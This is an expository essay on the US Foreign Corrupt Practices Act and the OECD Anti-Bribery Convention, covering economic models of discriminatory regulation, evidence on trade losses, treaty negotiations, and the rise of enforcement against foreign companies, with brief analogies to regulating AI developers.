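How much business a company loses to its rivals because of a law should depend on whether the law binds those rivals too. *Policeman for the World*, by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, supports this point with Beck and Maher's 1989 model. The model centers on the difference between discriminatory regulation, which binds only some competitors, and uniform regulation, which binds all or nearly all of them.

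An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An American company and a foreign company compete for a contract that would earn either of them 10, and the official in charge takes the higher bribe. With no law against bribery, they bid each other up to 10, the most the contract is worth to them. Either might win, but the official collects the contract's full value.

Suppose the American bidder now faces an expected penalty of 4 if it wins by bribery, for instance a one-in-ten chance of paying 40. It can offer no more than 6. The foreign bidder offers slightly more than 6, wins the contract and keeps almost 4.

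If both bidders face the same penalty, each can offer up to 6, so they bid each other up to that amount and either might win. The official collects 6, and the expected penalty uses up the remaining 4.

| Who faces the penalty | American's highest offer | Foreigner's highest offer | Winner | Bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 |
| American only | 6 | 10 | Foreigner | Just over 6 |
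| Both | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 |

In this example the bribe falls by about as much under the discriminatory rule as under the uniform one. But under the discriminatory rule, the foreign company wins the contract and gains most of the money that the official loses.

The result is worse with two foreign bidders. They push each other back up to 10, so the official loses nothing, and the law's only effect is to exclude the American. This case is probably more realistic for large contracts in the 1980s, when an American company could easily face both a French and a Japanese competitor.

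An American company with a much better product may still win. If the contract would earn it 15, it can pay the official 10, absorb an expected penalty of 4 and keep 1, instead of the 5 it would have kept without the law. A company whose advantage is smaller than the penalty loses the contract. If the contract would earn it 13, it can offer the official only 9, and the less efficient foreign company wins.

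Tax rules could have the same effect as a penalty. At a tax rate of 40 percent, a company that earns 10 keeps 6. If its government lets it deduct bribes, it can pay an official up to 10 and break even, because the bribe cancels the taxable profit. If not, it can pay only up to 6. A bidder that cannot deduct bribes is therefore at the same disadvantage as the American in the example when it competes with one that can, even if it is never prosecuted. American legislation of 1976 and 1977 attached tax penalties to foreign bribes.

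Officials don't always take the highest bribe, of course. In a model by Arbatskaya and Mialon (2017), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on Competitiveness*, companies spend money both on improving their offer and on bribes, and each kind of spending raises their chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The American company's chance is 1 / (1 + R), where

R = (c₁ / c₂)^(1 − w) × (b₁ / b₂)^w

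Here c is a company's cost of improving its offer, b is its cost of bribing, and w is the weight the official gives to bribes, from 0 to 1. Subscript 1 marks the American company and 2 the foreign one. If the companies are identical, R is 1 and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If a law doubles the American company's cost of bribing and the official weighs bribes and quality equally (w = 0.5), its chance falls to about 41 percent. If w is 0.8, its chance falls to about 36 percent.

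In this model, when the law binds only the American company, the foreign company may respond by bribing more. If the American company was the favourite, the law makes the contest closer, so the foreign company tries harder. If the American company was behind, the contest becomes more lopsided, and both companies spend less on bribes and on quality. Total bribery can rise if the American company is far better at competing on quality and the official is very corrupt. When the law binds both companies, both bribe less, and the one that was worse at bribing gains.

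These models explain why a discriminatory rule should hurt the companies it binds, but they cannot show how large the penalty of 4 actually was.

### What the trade and investment figures show

Four studies looked for the losses in economic data. In the earliest, *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act: A New Perspective* (1984), Graham compared American industry's market share in countries where the act was reportedly an important obstacle to trade with its share elsewhere. He found no difference and concluded that the act had not hurt American exports.

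Comparing market shares is sensible because it avoids blaming the law for changes in total trade. American exports grew after 1977, even in regions where a White House task force thought the act had done serious damage. A Commerce Department official told GAO that a weaker dollar caused the growth and that exports would have grown much more without the act. But a share calculated across all industries could easily hide losses in aircraft and construction, and Graham studied the law's first few years, when companies were still adjusting to it.

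Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991) found that the act had reduced American exports. According to the summary in *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade*, the decline was concentrated in countries where the United States had no regional advantage. This is what we would expect from the example of the company with the better product. An exporter that is well ahead of its rivals, perhaps because it is much closer to the customer, can still win sales under a handicap that would make an exporter without that lead lose them.

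Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found larger effects. Four indicators of American business activity in countries prone to bribery fell sharply after 1977: direct investment by American companies, capital per worker at their foreign affiliates, their participation in joint ventures, and exports of American aircraft. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without significantly reducing the importance of bribery in international business, as the example with two foreign bidders would suggest.

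Hines's study suggests that American business in corrupt countries declined, and chance is unlikely to explain why four different indicators moved together. It is less clear that the FCPA was the cause. The study's investment data covered only American multinationals, as *Corruption and Cross Border Investment Firm Level Evidence* notes, so they could not show whether companies from other countries were also investing less. A political shock such as the Iranian revolution of 1979, which ended most American business in Iran, could also look like an effect of the law.

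In *How Taxing is Corruption on International Investors?* (1997), Shang-Jin Wei studied investment from 14 countries in 45 host countries in 1990 and 1991. More corrupt countries received less investment, even after he accounted for other influences such as taxes, distance, shared language and political instability, according to *Corruption Deters Foreign Investment*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The 1997 paper estimated that an increase in corruption from Singapore's level to Mexico's deterred investors as much as a tax increase of more than 20 percentage points. The benchmark estimate in Wei (2000) was 50 points.

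American investors also avoided corrupt countries, but there was no statistically significant difference between their aversion and that of other investors. This seriously weakens the case for attributing American companies' reluctance to the FCPA, because investors from countries that allowed bribery, and in many cases made it tax-deductible, were about as reluctant. Investors have good reasons to avoid corrupt countries even if their own government lets them bribe, since bribes are expensive and officials who take them can demand more later.

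Wei's result does not refute Hines's, however. It describes 1990 and 1991, and without a comparable figure from before 1977 it cannot show whether American investors had changed. They might once have been unusually willing to invest in corrupt countries. The sample could also be too small to reveal a modest difference between American and other investors. And direct investment, such as building a factory, differs from selling aircraft or power stations to a government, where a single bribe can decide the sale.

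The studies also disagree partly because researchers cannot observe bribes directly. Graham classified countries by whether people had reported the act to be a problem there. Hines and Wei used ratings of each country's corruption, which depend on the raters' impressions. Corrupt countries also tend to be poor and unstable, so researchers who do not completely separate these traits will attribute the effects of one to another.

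Judging by these studies, the FCPA probably did not do great damage to American trade as a whole. A loss seems likely in a few industries that sell to governments, because the models predict it, the companies reported it, and Hines found it in aircraft exports, but nobody has measured it precisely.

### How a law with few prosecutions could cost anything

With only two FCPA cases a year across all of American business, an expected penalty of 4 on a contract worth 10 seems too high. A company that considered only the expected fine would have kept bribing and would not have lost contracts to bribers. So if companies did lose business, the law must have influenced them in some way other than through the fines the government imposed.

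One possibility is that the executives who would have had to approve the bribes feared being punished personally. They could go to prison and would have to pay their own fines, while most of the profit from a contract would go to the company. Even a tiny chance of prison may have been enough to deter someone with a comfortable salary.

The accounting provisions could also have changed companies' behaviour without any prosecutions. In GAO's survey, about 90 percent of respondents had written codes of conduct covering the use of company money. Almost all had reviewed their audit and control procedures because of the act, and more than three-quarters of those that did so had changed the procedures. About 55 percent had carried out special reviews to find areas where improper payments or similar violations were likely. These measures make bribery harder even when the Justice Department isn't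 paying attention, because the company's own accountants check for it.

Uncertainty about the law probably cost companies some business as well. The vague "reason to know" standard for payments through agents was in force until 1988, and in many countries a foreign company could not do business without an agent. A cautious lawyer would have advised staying out of those countries. The companies that told GAO they had lost business also strongly criticized the law as unclear. This kind of loss is particularly wasteful because giving up an honest sale does not prevent a bribe. It seems reasonable to infer that a vaguely worded duty on AI developers could likewise make them give up harmless work abroad, even if the government rarely enforced it.

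The scandals may also have mattered more than the statute. More than half of GAO's respondents had changed their codes of conduct in the four years before the act, while the SEC was uncovering payments and newspapers were writing about them. A quarter saw no need for further changes afterwards. Some of the decline that Hines found after 1977 might therefore have happened without the act, because of embarrassment and the SEC's investigations.

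Brewster concludes that American businesses' losses in the law's first two decades were "arguably moderate to low." She allows that the law may have deterred some bribery, but not much, because the risk of being caught was small.

### Why Congress never repealed the law

It is not obvious why the FCPA lasted. Business organisations complained about it constantly, and from 1981 the administration largely agreed with them. Economic theory would not predict its survival either. Stephan (2012), in *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law*, explains that states tend to regulate too little when they bear the costs and other countries get the benefits. Honest government in the countries where American companies did business mainly benefited those countries' citizens.

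The political scientist Ellen Gutterman attributes the law's survival to a norm against corruption. As Brewster describes her argument, Americans opposed corruption so strongly that no politician could give a respectable reason for voting to allow bribery, however much trade it might bring. Congress kept a policy that Gutterman thinks was costly, and she argues that theories based on material interests cannot explain this.

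The arguments in Congress offer some support. In the early 1980s, supporters of a Senate bill, S. 708, wanted to clarify the act. Brenna's *Amending the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* quotes a critic who said of the bill, "It guts the law," and a speaker on the other side who called the act a "self imposed constraint to exports" but did not object to the country's strong stance against bribery. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt observe that companies found it hard to oppose the law openly because they feared the public would think they favoured bribery.

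Brewster accepts that moral opposition to bribery mattered but thinks it could not have protected the law alone. She argues that the executive branch also protected the law by deliberately enforcing it weakly. Companies wanted light monitoring and sympathetic settlements, and the administration could provide both without going to Congress. In her account, this kept the law's costs low enough for business to tolerate while the United States kept the foreign-policy benefit of having banned bribery, so Congress never had to choose between morality and trade.

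The enforcement record fits Brewster's account well, but it does not prove that weak enforcement was deliberate. She infers a strategy largely from the small number of cases, the modest penalties, the lack of resources and the attitudes of Reagan's officials. An agency with a few prosecutors, evidence far away and other priorities would have produced much the same record without any plan.

Gutterman and Brewster explain different things and could both be right. The norm made open repeal almost impossible, and weak enforcement made repeal unnecessary. This is consistent with what Congress did in 1988, when it dropped "reason to know" and added the defences for lawful payments and reasonable expenses but left the ban in place. Politicians could evidently vote to make the law clearer and somewhat narrower, as long as they did not vote to allow bribery.

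Companies kept complaining despite weak enforcement because they could still face an embarrassing prosecution, and some kept asking for repeal. After its own case in 1992, General Electric decided to obey the law strictly and wanted its foreign competitors to have to do the same. Brewster reports that Boeing and the drug company Merck also came to favour stronger rules everywhere. By the mid-1990s, some of the largest companies bound by the ban were lobbying for other governments to adopt it.

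## How the ban became a treaty

American officials began asking other governments to ban foreign bribery before Congress had passed the FCPA, and they expected quick results. Several senators argued that passing the statute would show leadership and give American negotiators more leverage. According to Brewster, some legislators thought other countries might pass similar laws without a treaty. No other country did so, and the treaty took twenty years.

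### The failures of the 1970s

The United States made its hardest push for a ban in the United Nations Economic and Social Council. The draft agreement would have banned "illicit payments" to foreign officials, but governments could not agree on what was illicit. Rich and poor countries disagreed about whether to count every payment to South Africa's apartheid government, which would presumably have included a mining company's ordinary taxes. Cold War rivalry made agreement harder, and the talks collapsed in 1979 (Pieth, Low and Bonucci, 2014, *The OECD Convention on Bribery*). The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide business association, had written rules of conduct to accompany the UN agreement, but they had little effect without it.

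The OECD got further in 1976, when its members adopted a declaration on multinational companies that included a general principle against bribery. They were responding to widespread public anger at multinationals, and bribery was only one of the complaints. The OECD did not follow up on the principle, and no member changed its policy because of it.

American negotiators also tried to add rules on bribery to the Tokyo Round, the 1970s negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which then governed most world trade. Other governments blocked the attempt because they did not consider corruption a trade issue. The objection had some basis. Brewster and Dryden explain in *Building Multilateral Anticorruption Enforcement* that trade agreements mainly deal with governments' official policies, such as tariffs, whereas a bribe is an unofficial barrier that no government admits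 to.

A second obstacle arose later at the GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), where other countries wanted better access to the American market in return for a rule against bribery. American negotiators refused because they thought honest competition benefited everyone. Abbott (2001), in *Rule-Making in the WTO*, attributes much of the WTO's inaction to the major governments' political incentives rather than to the organisation itself. This seems right, because the same governments were unenthusiastic elsewhere too.

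### Slow progress at the OECD

When Congress amended the FCPA in 1988, it told the president to seek an agreement with the country's main competitors and named the OECD as the preferred place to negotiate. The American government raised the matter there in 1989.

Little happened for several years. Governments, including the American one, sent junior officials. The OECD's governing council gave the group cautious one-year mandates, first to compare members' laws and then to study what might be feasible. Pieth, who chaired the group, recalls that businesses were uninterested and that no campaigning organisation supported the work. Brewster reports that some governments' embassy staff helped companies work out whom to bribe and arranged for "consultants" to deliver the money.

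The American effort became much more serious in 1993. Warren Christopher, President Clinton's secretary of state, had worked on the FCPA under President Carter, and he pressed other governments hard for an agreement. Pieth and colleagues think the previous administration, under George H. W. Bush, would probably have accepted their refusal, if only because that would have given it a reason to weaken or abolish the FCPA.

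In 1994 the OECD's members adopted a recommendation to "deter, prevent and combat" the bribery of foreign officials. It was not binding and only listed subjects for each government to examine, such as criminal law, accounting and taxes. But governments had never before publicly promised to take concrete steps against foreign bribery, and they agreed to review one another's progress.

The 1994 text mentioned tax rules only as one of the measures governments might take. Members did not agree to recommend ending tax deductions for foreign bribes until April 1996. The delay shows how little some of them wanted to give up, since ending a tax deduction requires no prosecutors and brings in revenue.

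### From recommendation to treaty

Also in 1996, the council accepted that members should make foreign bribery a crime. The working group had assumed since 1993 that a non-binding recommendation would be the quickest way to get countries with very different legal systems to change their laws. But in the final round of talks, several governments led by France and Germany said a criminal ban needed a treaty. Germany wanted to negotiate it at the UN, and France at the WTO.

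This could have delayed the ban for years, whatever the two governments intended, because neither organisation had managed to agree on a binding ban on foreign bribery. But the argument for a treaty was reasonable. A government that outlaws its companies' bribes wants to know that its rivals will do the same, and a recommendation gives it little assurance of that.

The members settled the dispute in May 1997 with a compromise. They would submit bills to their parliaments by April 1998 and try to pass them by the end of that year. Meanwhile, they would negotiate an OECD treaty with the same content, ready for signature by the end of 1997. A government therefore could not use the treaty talks as a reason to delay its own legislation.

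The group drafted the treaty over the summer, partly at an informal meeting in Lugano, and finished it at two conferences in October and November. Ministers signed it in Paris on December 17, 1997.

The negotiators also had to decide when the treaty would take effect, because no government wanted to bind its companies before its rivals did. Under Article 15 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), the treaty would take effect once five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, if those five accounted for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports. In the table of export shares attached to the treaty, the five largest exporters after the United States total 57.6 percent, so no five countries could meet the condition without the United States.

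Japan, Germany, the United States, Britain and Canada ratified the treaty between October and December 1998. Together they had about 66 percent, and the treaty took effect on February 15, 1999. Countries that ratified later were bound later, which gave some exporters extra time. France ratified in July 2000 and Italy that December. Britain's implementing law came into force only in February 2002.

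### Why governments agreed

Pieth and colleagues compare the negotiations to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They cite Daniel Tarullo, the lead American negotiator, and others for the comparison.

In an example with invented numbers, two equally good companies from different countries compete for a contract worth 10 to either of them. If neither bribes, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. If only one bribes, it wins with a bribe of 2 and keeps 8. If both bribe, they push the bribe up to 8, so each has an even chance of keeping 2, which is worth 1 on average. Companies in this example obey a ban if their government imposes one.

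| | Government B allows bribery | Government B bans bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Government A allows bribery | A's company 1, B's company 1 | A's company 8, B's company 0 |
| Government A bans bribery | A's company 0, B's company 8 | A's company 5, B's company 5 |

Each company earns more if its own government allows bribery, whatever the other government does. But both companies earn 5 if both governments ban it, and only 1 if neither does. A treaty can get both governments to ban bribery if each trusts the other to comply, which explains why the negotiators cared so much about timing and about reviewing each other.

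The comparison does not fit the United States, because it had already imposed its ban. A French company competing with an American one was in the position worth 8, and a treaty would reduce this to 5. France had no commercial reason to agree unless it thought Congress might repeal the FCPA, and by the mid-1990s that looked unlikely. Prosecutions such as General Electric's and Lockheed's had convinced American companies that the law would remain. But French companies also competed with German and Japanese ones, and in that competition a treaty could move them from a position worth 1 to one worth 5.

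Commercial interest therefore gave the European governments reasons both to accept the treaty and to refuse it, and they leaned towards refusing. The British, French and German governments all resisted at first because they feared that their companies would lose big arms and construction contracts. Something other than commercial interest must have changed their minds, and there are five main possible explanations.

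American pressure is the only factor that was present from beginning to end. Brewster argues that the treaty would almost certainly not exist without the FCPA. That is a strong claim, but no other government seems to have campaigned for a treaty before 1989. Still, pressure was not enough by itself, since the United States had also pushed hard in the 1970s without success.

American companies changed sides between the 1977 ban and the treaty. By the mid-1990s General Electric was lobbying for a treaty through the International Chamber of Commerce, whose members included the European companies that a treaty would bind. The unilateral ban had given some very large American companies a lasting reason to want their rivals regulated. Before 1977 they had no such reason, and Lockheed's chairman could simply oppose a ban. American companies had no votes in France or Germany, so their support helps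 explain why the US government kept pressing for a treaty, but not why European governments agreed to one.

Scandals at home are the best explanation for Europe's change. In the 1990s, corruption became an election issue in Germany, France and Britain. Brewster cites Michael Gadbaw and Timothy Richards's account that France supported the OECD's initiative in 1994 because its government could not risk looking soft on corruption while scandals were breaking in France, Italy and Germany. A treaty also let politicians show that they had acted and move on to other subjects. The end of the Cold War may have made such scandals more likely. Pieth and colleagues note the view that Italian prosecutors could pursue corrupt parties only once nobody needed those parties as a barrier against communism.

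New research also made bribery harder to defend. In the 1960s some prominent scholars had thought bribery could be useful. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that a rigid bureaucracy was even worse if it was honest, because nobody could get around it. The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, long treated corruption as a political matter outside its remit, because its rules told staff to judge projects by their economic effects. By the 1990s economists had evidence that corruption damaged investment and growth, and in 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, called it a "cancer" and an economic problem. This removed an argument that governments had relied on, but the Bank's change came two years after the OECD's first recommendation, so it cannot have started the process.

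Transparency International, an organisation that grew out of a dispute inside the World Bank over corruption, also mattered mostly towards the end. Its staff worked with Tarullo to build support for a treaty, and in 1995 the working group began meeting regularly with it and other outside groups. Near the end of the negotiations, Transparency International drafted a letter supporting the treaty, which the heads of large international companies signed. The letter probably helped to persuade hesitant governments, which could no longer say that all their exporters opposed the treaty.

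Abbott and Snidal (2002) argue in *Values and Interests* that moral beliefs and material interests worked together at the turning points in these negotiations, and that neither can fully explain them alone. Pieth and colleagues dispute their history of the years before 1994, a period they think American academics often get wrong because the documents are hard to obtain. The general argument still fits the evidence, because a government worried only about exports would have refused, while moral concern alone would have led it to act in 1976.

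Governments were probably also more willing to sign because the treaty left each of them in charge of prosecuting its own companies. Those that expected to enforce the ban weakly could satisfy Washington and their own voters without risking many contracts. Most governments prosecuted very few companies for years afterwards, and Tarullo himself later criticised the treaty as ineffective.

### Why the OECD succeeded where the UN and GATT failed

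Most of the companies in a position to pay large bribes abroad were based in OECD countries. Even in 2011, those countries accounted for roughly 63 percent of the world's exports and 79 percent of outgoing foreign direct investment. A ban among a few dozen rich countries could therefore protect each member's companies from bribery by most of their competitors. At the UN, the same governments had to negotiate with many others whose companies hardly competed for contracts abroad.

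The OECD also narrowed its task by banning only the payment of bribes. Punishing recipients too would have let one country's courts decide who counted as an official in another, whereas a state can regulate its own companies without another state's agreement. Pieth and colleagues call the approach "collective unilateralism". Each party does what the United States did alone in 1977 and forbids bribery of officials anywhere, including in countries that never joined the treaty. Brewster and Dryden add that this approach can compensate for host states that have laws against corruption but rarely enforce them.

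The negotiators also let members use different laws to meet the treaty's requirements. They asked for "functional equivalence", which means that a country's legal system as a whole has to achieve what the treaty requires. This let them finish in months, because countries did not have to reconcile very different criminal codes.

But the OECD had nearly the same main members in 1976, when it produced only a principle that nobody applied. Choosing the OECD made a treaty easier to conclude, but only after the European governments had a reason to want one.

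### What the Convention requires

Article 1 obliges each party to make it a crime to offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign official, directly or through an intermediary, in order to obtain business or another improper advantage. The offence is close to the FCPA's but does not mention political parties or candidates. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997), which the negotiators adopted along with the treaty, exempt small payments to speed up routine work and payments that the host state's written law allows, as the FCPA does. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it was the best bidder or that everyone in the host state pays bribes.

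Article 2 requires each party to make companies liable as well as individuals. A party whose legal system does not recognise crimes by companies may use civil or administrative penalties instead, as long as they are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Convention has no rule on when a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's acts. In 2009 the OECD recommended that companies should not be able to escape responsibility by bribing through a related company.

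Article 4 requires every party to establish jurisdiction over bribery that takes place at least partly on its territory. According to the commentaries, this should be read broadly, so that a slight physical connection is enough. Article 4(2) requires nationality-based jurisdiction only from a party that already "has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences committed abroad", and that party must apply the same principles to foreign bribery. A party that prosecutes its nationals only for certain kinds of crime abroad may apply its usual principles for choosing them. A party may also require that the act was illegal where it happened, although any local law against the act satisfies this condition.

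The treaty that spread the American ban therefore does not require every member to regulate its nationals abroad, which the United States has done since 1998. Two other provisions narrow the gap. Article 4(4) requires each party to review whether its jurisdiction is effective against foreign bribery and to correct it if it is not. Article 10 requires each party to be able either to extradite its nationals for foreign bribery or to prosecute them itself, but companies cannot be extradited. A treaty on AI developers that copied these clauses would be weakest in cases against companies, which matter most, and it would do better to require nationality-based jurisdiction over companies outright.

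The Convention also does not define a company's nationality, so each party applies its own test of incorporation, headquarters or control. If two parties have jurisdiction over the same bribe and one requests a consultation, Article 4(3) requires them to discuss which should prosecute, but it gives neither priority.

Article 5 is aimed at governments that might protect their own exporters, since the home state of a bribing company usually gains from the contract. Prosecutors keep their ordinary discretion, but they may not consider the national economic interest, the effect on relations with another state, or who the suspect is. However, the article does not require any particular prosecution, and a prosecutor who drops a case for a forbidden reason can usually give a permitted one, such as weak evidence.

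Article 8 requires each party to prohibit the secret accounts, invented expenses and false documents that companies use to pay or hide foreign bribes. It is narrower than the FCPA's accounting provisions, which require accurate records whether or not anyone is hiding a bribe, but it is not limited to companies with listed shares. According to the commentaries, the false entry is usually made in the company's home country, even when the bribery takes place abroad. A state that does not use nationality-based jurisdiction can therefore still punish the company for false accounting on the state's own territory.

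Article 9 is meant to make it easier to get evidence from abroad. The parties must help each other's investigations promptly, as far as their laws allow, and may not refuse on grounds of bank secrecy. Many countries assist only if the conduct is a crime in both places, but the parties must treat this condition as met for bribery that the Convention covers. Article 12 requires the parties to take part in monitoring by the Working Group on Bribery, where they review each other.

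### The UN convention and the countries outside

The UN eventually adopted its own treaty, the Convention against Corruption, in 2003, six years after the OECD's. It also covers domestic bribery, prevention and the return of stolen money. Article 16 requires parties to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials, but only to consider criminalising the officials' acceptance of bribes.

Its nationality clause is weaker than the OECD's. Under Article 42, a state "may" establish jurisdiction over offences that its nationals commit abroad. It must do so only if it refuses to extradite them because they are its nationals. A state that punishes its citizens for other crimes they commit abroad can therefore leave out foreign bribery, which the OECD treaty would not normally allow.

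The UN convention has far more members than the OECD's. Spahn (2012) counted 165, compared with 39. But the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* argues that the OECD treaty is far more effective and attributes this mostly to its rigorous peer review, while acknowledging that the effect is hard to measure.

The OECD Convention now has 46 parties, according to the OECD (2026). *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* (Fromholz) lists them as the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa. *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Ukraine completed the legal steps to join. The Convention binds a new party from the sixtieth day after it deposits its accession papers, so Ukraine should become the forty-seventh party in early 2027.

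China and India are the most important countries outside the treaty, and Stephan notes that critics of strict enforcement usually name their companies as the ones that would benefit from it. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined either. To join, a country must be a member of the OECD or a full participant in the Working Group, which admits only countries that are able and willing to apply the rules and whose membership would benefit both sides. China, India, Indonesia, Latvia, Malaysia and Peru were attending as observers in 2014, but only Latvia and Peru have since become parties.

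China and India belong to the UN convention, so they must make foreign bribery a crime. But the OECD treaty does not require them to let other exporting countries examine whether they prosecute it. A Chinese or Indian company that bribes an official in Africa may face little risk of prosecution at home, although the FCPA may still apply.

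## Prosecuting foreign rivals and what it did to competition

By 1999 most of the countries whose companies competed with American ones had promised to prosecute foreign bribery, but for years few of them did. American prosecutors did much of the enforcement instead, charging foreign companies as well as American ones. Brewster counts 428 FCPA cases between 1997 and 2016, compared with 40 in the twenty years before.

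Christensen and colleagues sort companies by nationality and leave out cases against individuals, so their totals are smaller than counts that include them. From 1977 to 2004, the U.S. government brought 49 bribery cases against American companies and 4 against foreign ones. From 2005 to 2017, it brought 187 against American companies and 97 against foreign ones.

Penalties rose even more steeply. On Brewster's list, the ten largest by late 2016 were:

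| Company | Home country | Year | Penalty (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Germany | 2008 | 800 |
| Alstom | France | 2014 | 772 |
| KBR/Halliburton | United States | 2009 | 579 |
| Och-Ziff | United States | 2016 | 412 |
| BAE Systems | Britain | 2010 | 400 |
| Total | France | 2013 | 398 |
| VimpelCom | Netherlands | 2016 | 398 |
| Alcoa | United States | 2014 | 384 |
| Eni/Snamprogetti | Italy/Netherlands | 2010 | 365 |
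| Technip | France | 2010 | 338 |

Seven of the ten were foreign. Adjusted for inflation, Technip's penalty was more than twice the combined total of the ten largest penalties from 1977 to 1996.

Foreign companies' share of the list has since grown, and by March 2026 they accounted for nine of the ten largest settlements, according to *Pattern or Paranoia* (Luskin and Vuona, 2026). The French aerospace company Airbus agreed to a $2.3 billion settlement in 2020, almost three times the size of Siemens's.

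### How prosecutors reached foreign companies

About three-quarters of the FCPA cases against companies rest on the defendant's status as an issuer. In 1977 few foreign companies had shares on American exchanges, and the SEC exempted those that offered only depositary receipts. In 1983 it began to treat companies with exchange-traded receipts as issuers. By 1997, Brewster writes, almost all major multinationals had American listings, directly or through receipts. They had listed to reach American investors, and doing so made them subject to the FCPA.

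This is true only of very large companies. Christensen and colleagues examined 6,488 multinationals from treaty countries, and only about 3 percent had registered receipts. Those companies were about 5 percentage points more likely to face an FCPA case between 2005 and 2017 than similar foreign companies with no American ties. American companies were about 2 points more likely to face one, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

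Listed companies were easier to pursue because the SEC could charge them under the accounting provisions without proving a bribe. Nearly three-quarters of the cases included an accounting violation, while 63 percent included a violation of the bribery ban. When Siemens settled in 2008, the parent company pleaded guilty to violating the accounting provisions rather than the ban.

But a foreign company usually keeps its records abroad, and before the treaty other governments refused to help American investigators get them. Foreign authorities have since cooperated in 53 of the 101 cases against foreign companies, all of them after 2004. About two-thirds of the cooperating agencies were in the defendant's home country, and fewer than a tenth were in the country where the company had allegedly paid the bribes.

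Officials can become unpopular at home for helping Americans prosecute a company from their own country, and Brewster reports that some passed on evidence quietly. British authorities shut down an investigation of the arms maker BAE Systems for political reasons, but American prosecutors built a case on the British investigators' work, and the company later settled with both countries.

Prosecutors also began using agreements that let them penalize companies without a trial. The Justice Department first used a non-prosecution agreement in an FCPA case in December 2004, and first used a deferred prosecution agreement in one a month later. Under both, the company admits what it did, pays a penalty and promises to reform, and the department doesn't take it to trial. The department has since resolved about three-quarters of its corporate FCPA cases this way. Companies get a quicker and more predictable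 end to the case, and prosecutors get a penalty without having to prove their case, including jurisdiction, to a jury.

American prosecutors used most of these methods in a case about a gas project on Bonny Island in Nigeria. KBR, an American company, had formed a joint venture to build it with Technip, Eni's subsidiary Snamprogetti and Japan's JGC. According to *Do Corporate Regulations Deter or Stimulate Investment?* (Crippa, 2023), the partners allegedly paid $180 million in bribes between 1995 and 2004 to win contracts worth $6 billion. French investigators looking into Technip alerted American authorities, and all four partners paid penalties in the United States. Twenty years earlier, American prosecutors would probably have reached only KBR.

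### Whether the treaty or Sarbanes-Oxley explains the increase

Prosecutors had been able to charge listed foreign companies from the start, but they long held back. Brewster argues that this restraint was political, like their leniency towards American companies. Charging foreign ones would have started a quarrel with governments that saw nothing wrong with the payments.

The treaty removed this obstacle. Governments that had signed it could no longer dismiss the ban as a peculiarly American moral concern. They had also accepted that a slight territorial link was enough for jurisdiction and promised to share evidence. Prosecutors could now charge both American companies and their foreign rivals, a strategy that Brewster calls "international-competition neutral".

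Officials described their aims in similar terms. Alice Fisher, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, told lawyers in 2006 that the department enforced the statute because it was "good for U.S. business". Lanny Breuer, who later held the same post, said in 2010 that over half of the corporate settlements of the previous five years had involved foreign companies or their American subsidiaries.

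If Brewster is right, the treaty worked in a way its designers had not planned. They expected each member to prosecute its own companies, but most members prosecuted hardly anyone themselves and helped the United States prosecute instead.

Another possible cause is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. It requires executives to certify their company's accounts personally, and companies and their auditors to assess internal controls and publish the results. Companies that checked their books more carefully found more suspicious payments, and many reported them in the hope of a lighter penalty. Self-reporting became the most common way for cases against both American and foreign companies to come to light.

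The increase began before Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating at least 75 foreign bribery cases in 1998, and the two agencies brought 12 cases in 2001, having never before brought more than five in a year. But there were hardly any foreign defendants until 2005, six years after the treaty took effect, and by then much else had changed. In 2004, the main Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls took effect for most companies, *United States v. Kay* extended the ban beyond bribes for government contracts, and prosecutors began to use the new settlements. Many governments had also become more cooperative after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

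Brewster concludes that the treaty made the increase possible and Sarbanes-Oxley accelerated it. This seems right, because better bookkeeping explains why more bribery came to light but not why governments handed over evidence against their own companies. In 99 of the 101 cases against foreign companies, the defendant came from a country that had joined the treaty. This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since most multinationals with American listings probably came from those countries anyway.

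### What happened to investment

If the new prosecutions made competition fairer, American companies should not have lost more ground in corrupt countries than their rivals did. Christensen and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The study first examined direct investment from 135 countries into 145 countries between 2002 and 2012. It took 2005 as the start of serious enforcement and compared investment before and after that year, in highly corrupt and less corrupt host countries, and from treaty members and non-members. Because it combined these comparisons, the method would not attribute a change to the FCPA if investment fell everywhere after 2005 or if all investors lost interest in corrupt countries.

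Investment from treaty members in highly corrupt countries fell by about 2.8 percent relative to the comparison groups, or 2.9 percent with the United States excluded. For the United States alone, the estimated fall was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers therefore found no sign that American companies had lost more than their competitors from other rich countries. Beck and Maher's model would predict this result if the law had come closer to binding everyone.

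American prosecutors, rather than the companies' own governments, seem to have caused the fall. Investment from countries that had never actively enforced their own bans fell by 3.0 percent, practically the same as investment from other countries. Portfolio investment, such as buying small shareholdings on a stock exchange, did not fall. This suggests that other bad news about a country did not cause the fall, because passive shareholders would react to such news but have little reason to worry about the FCPA.

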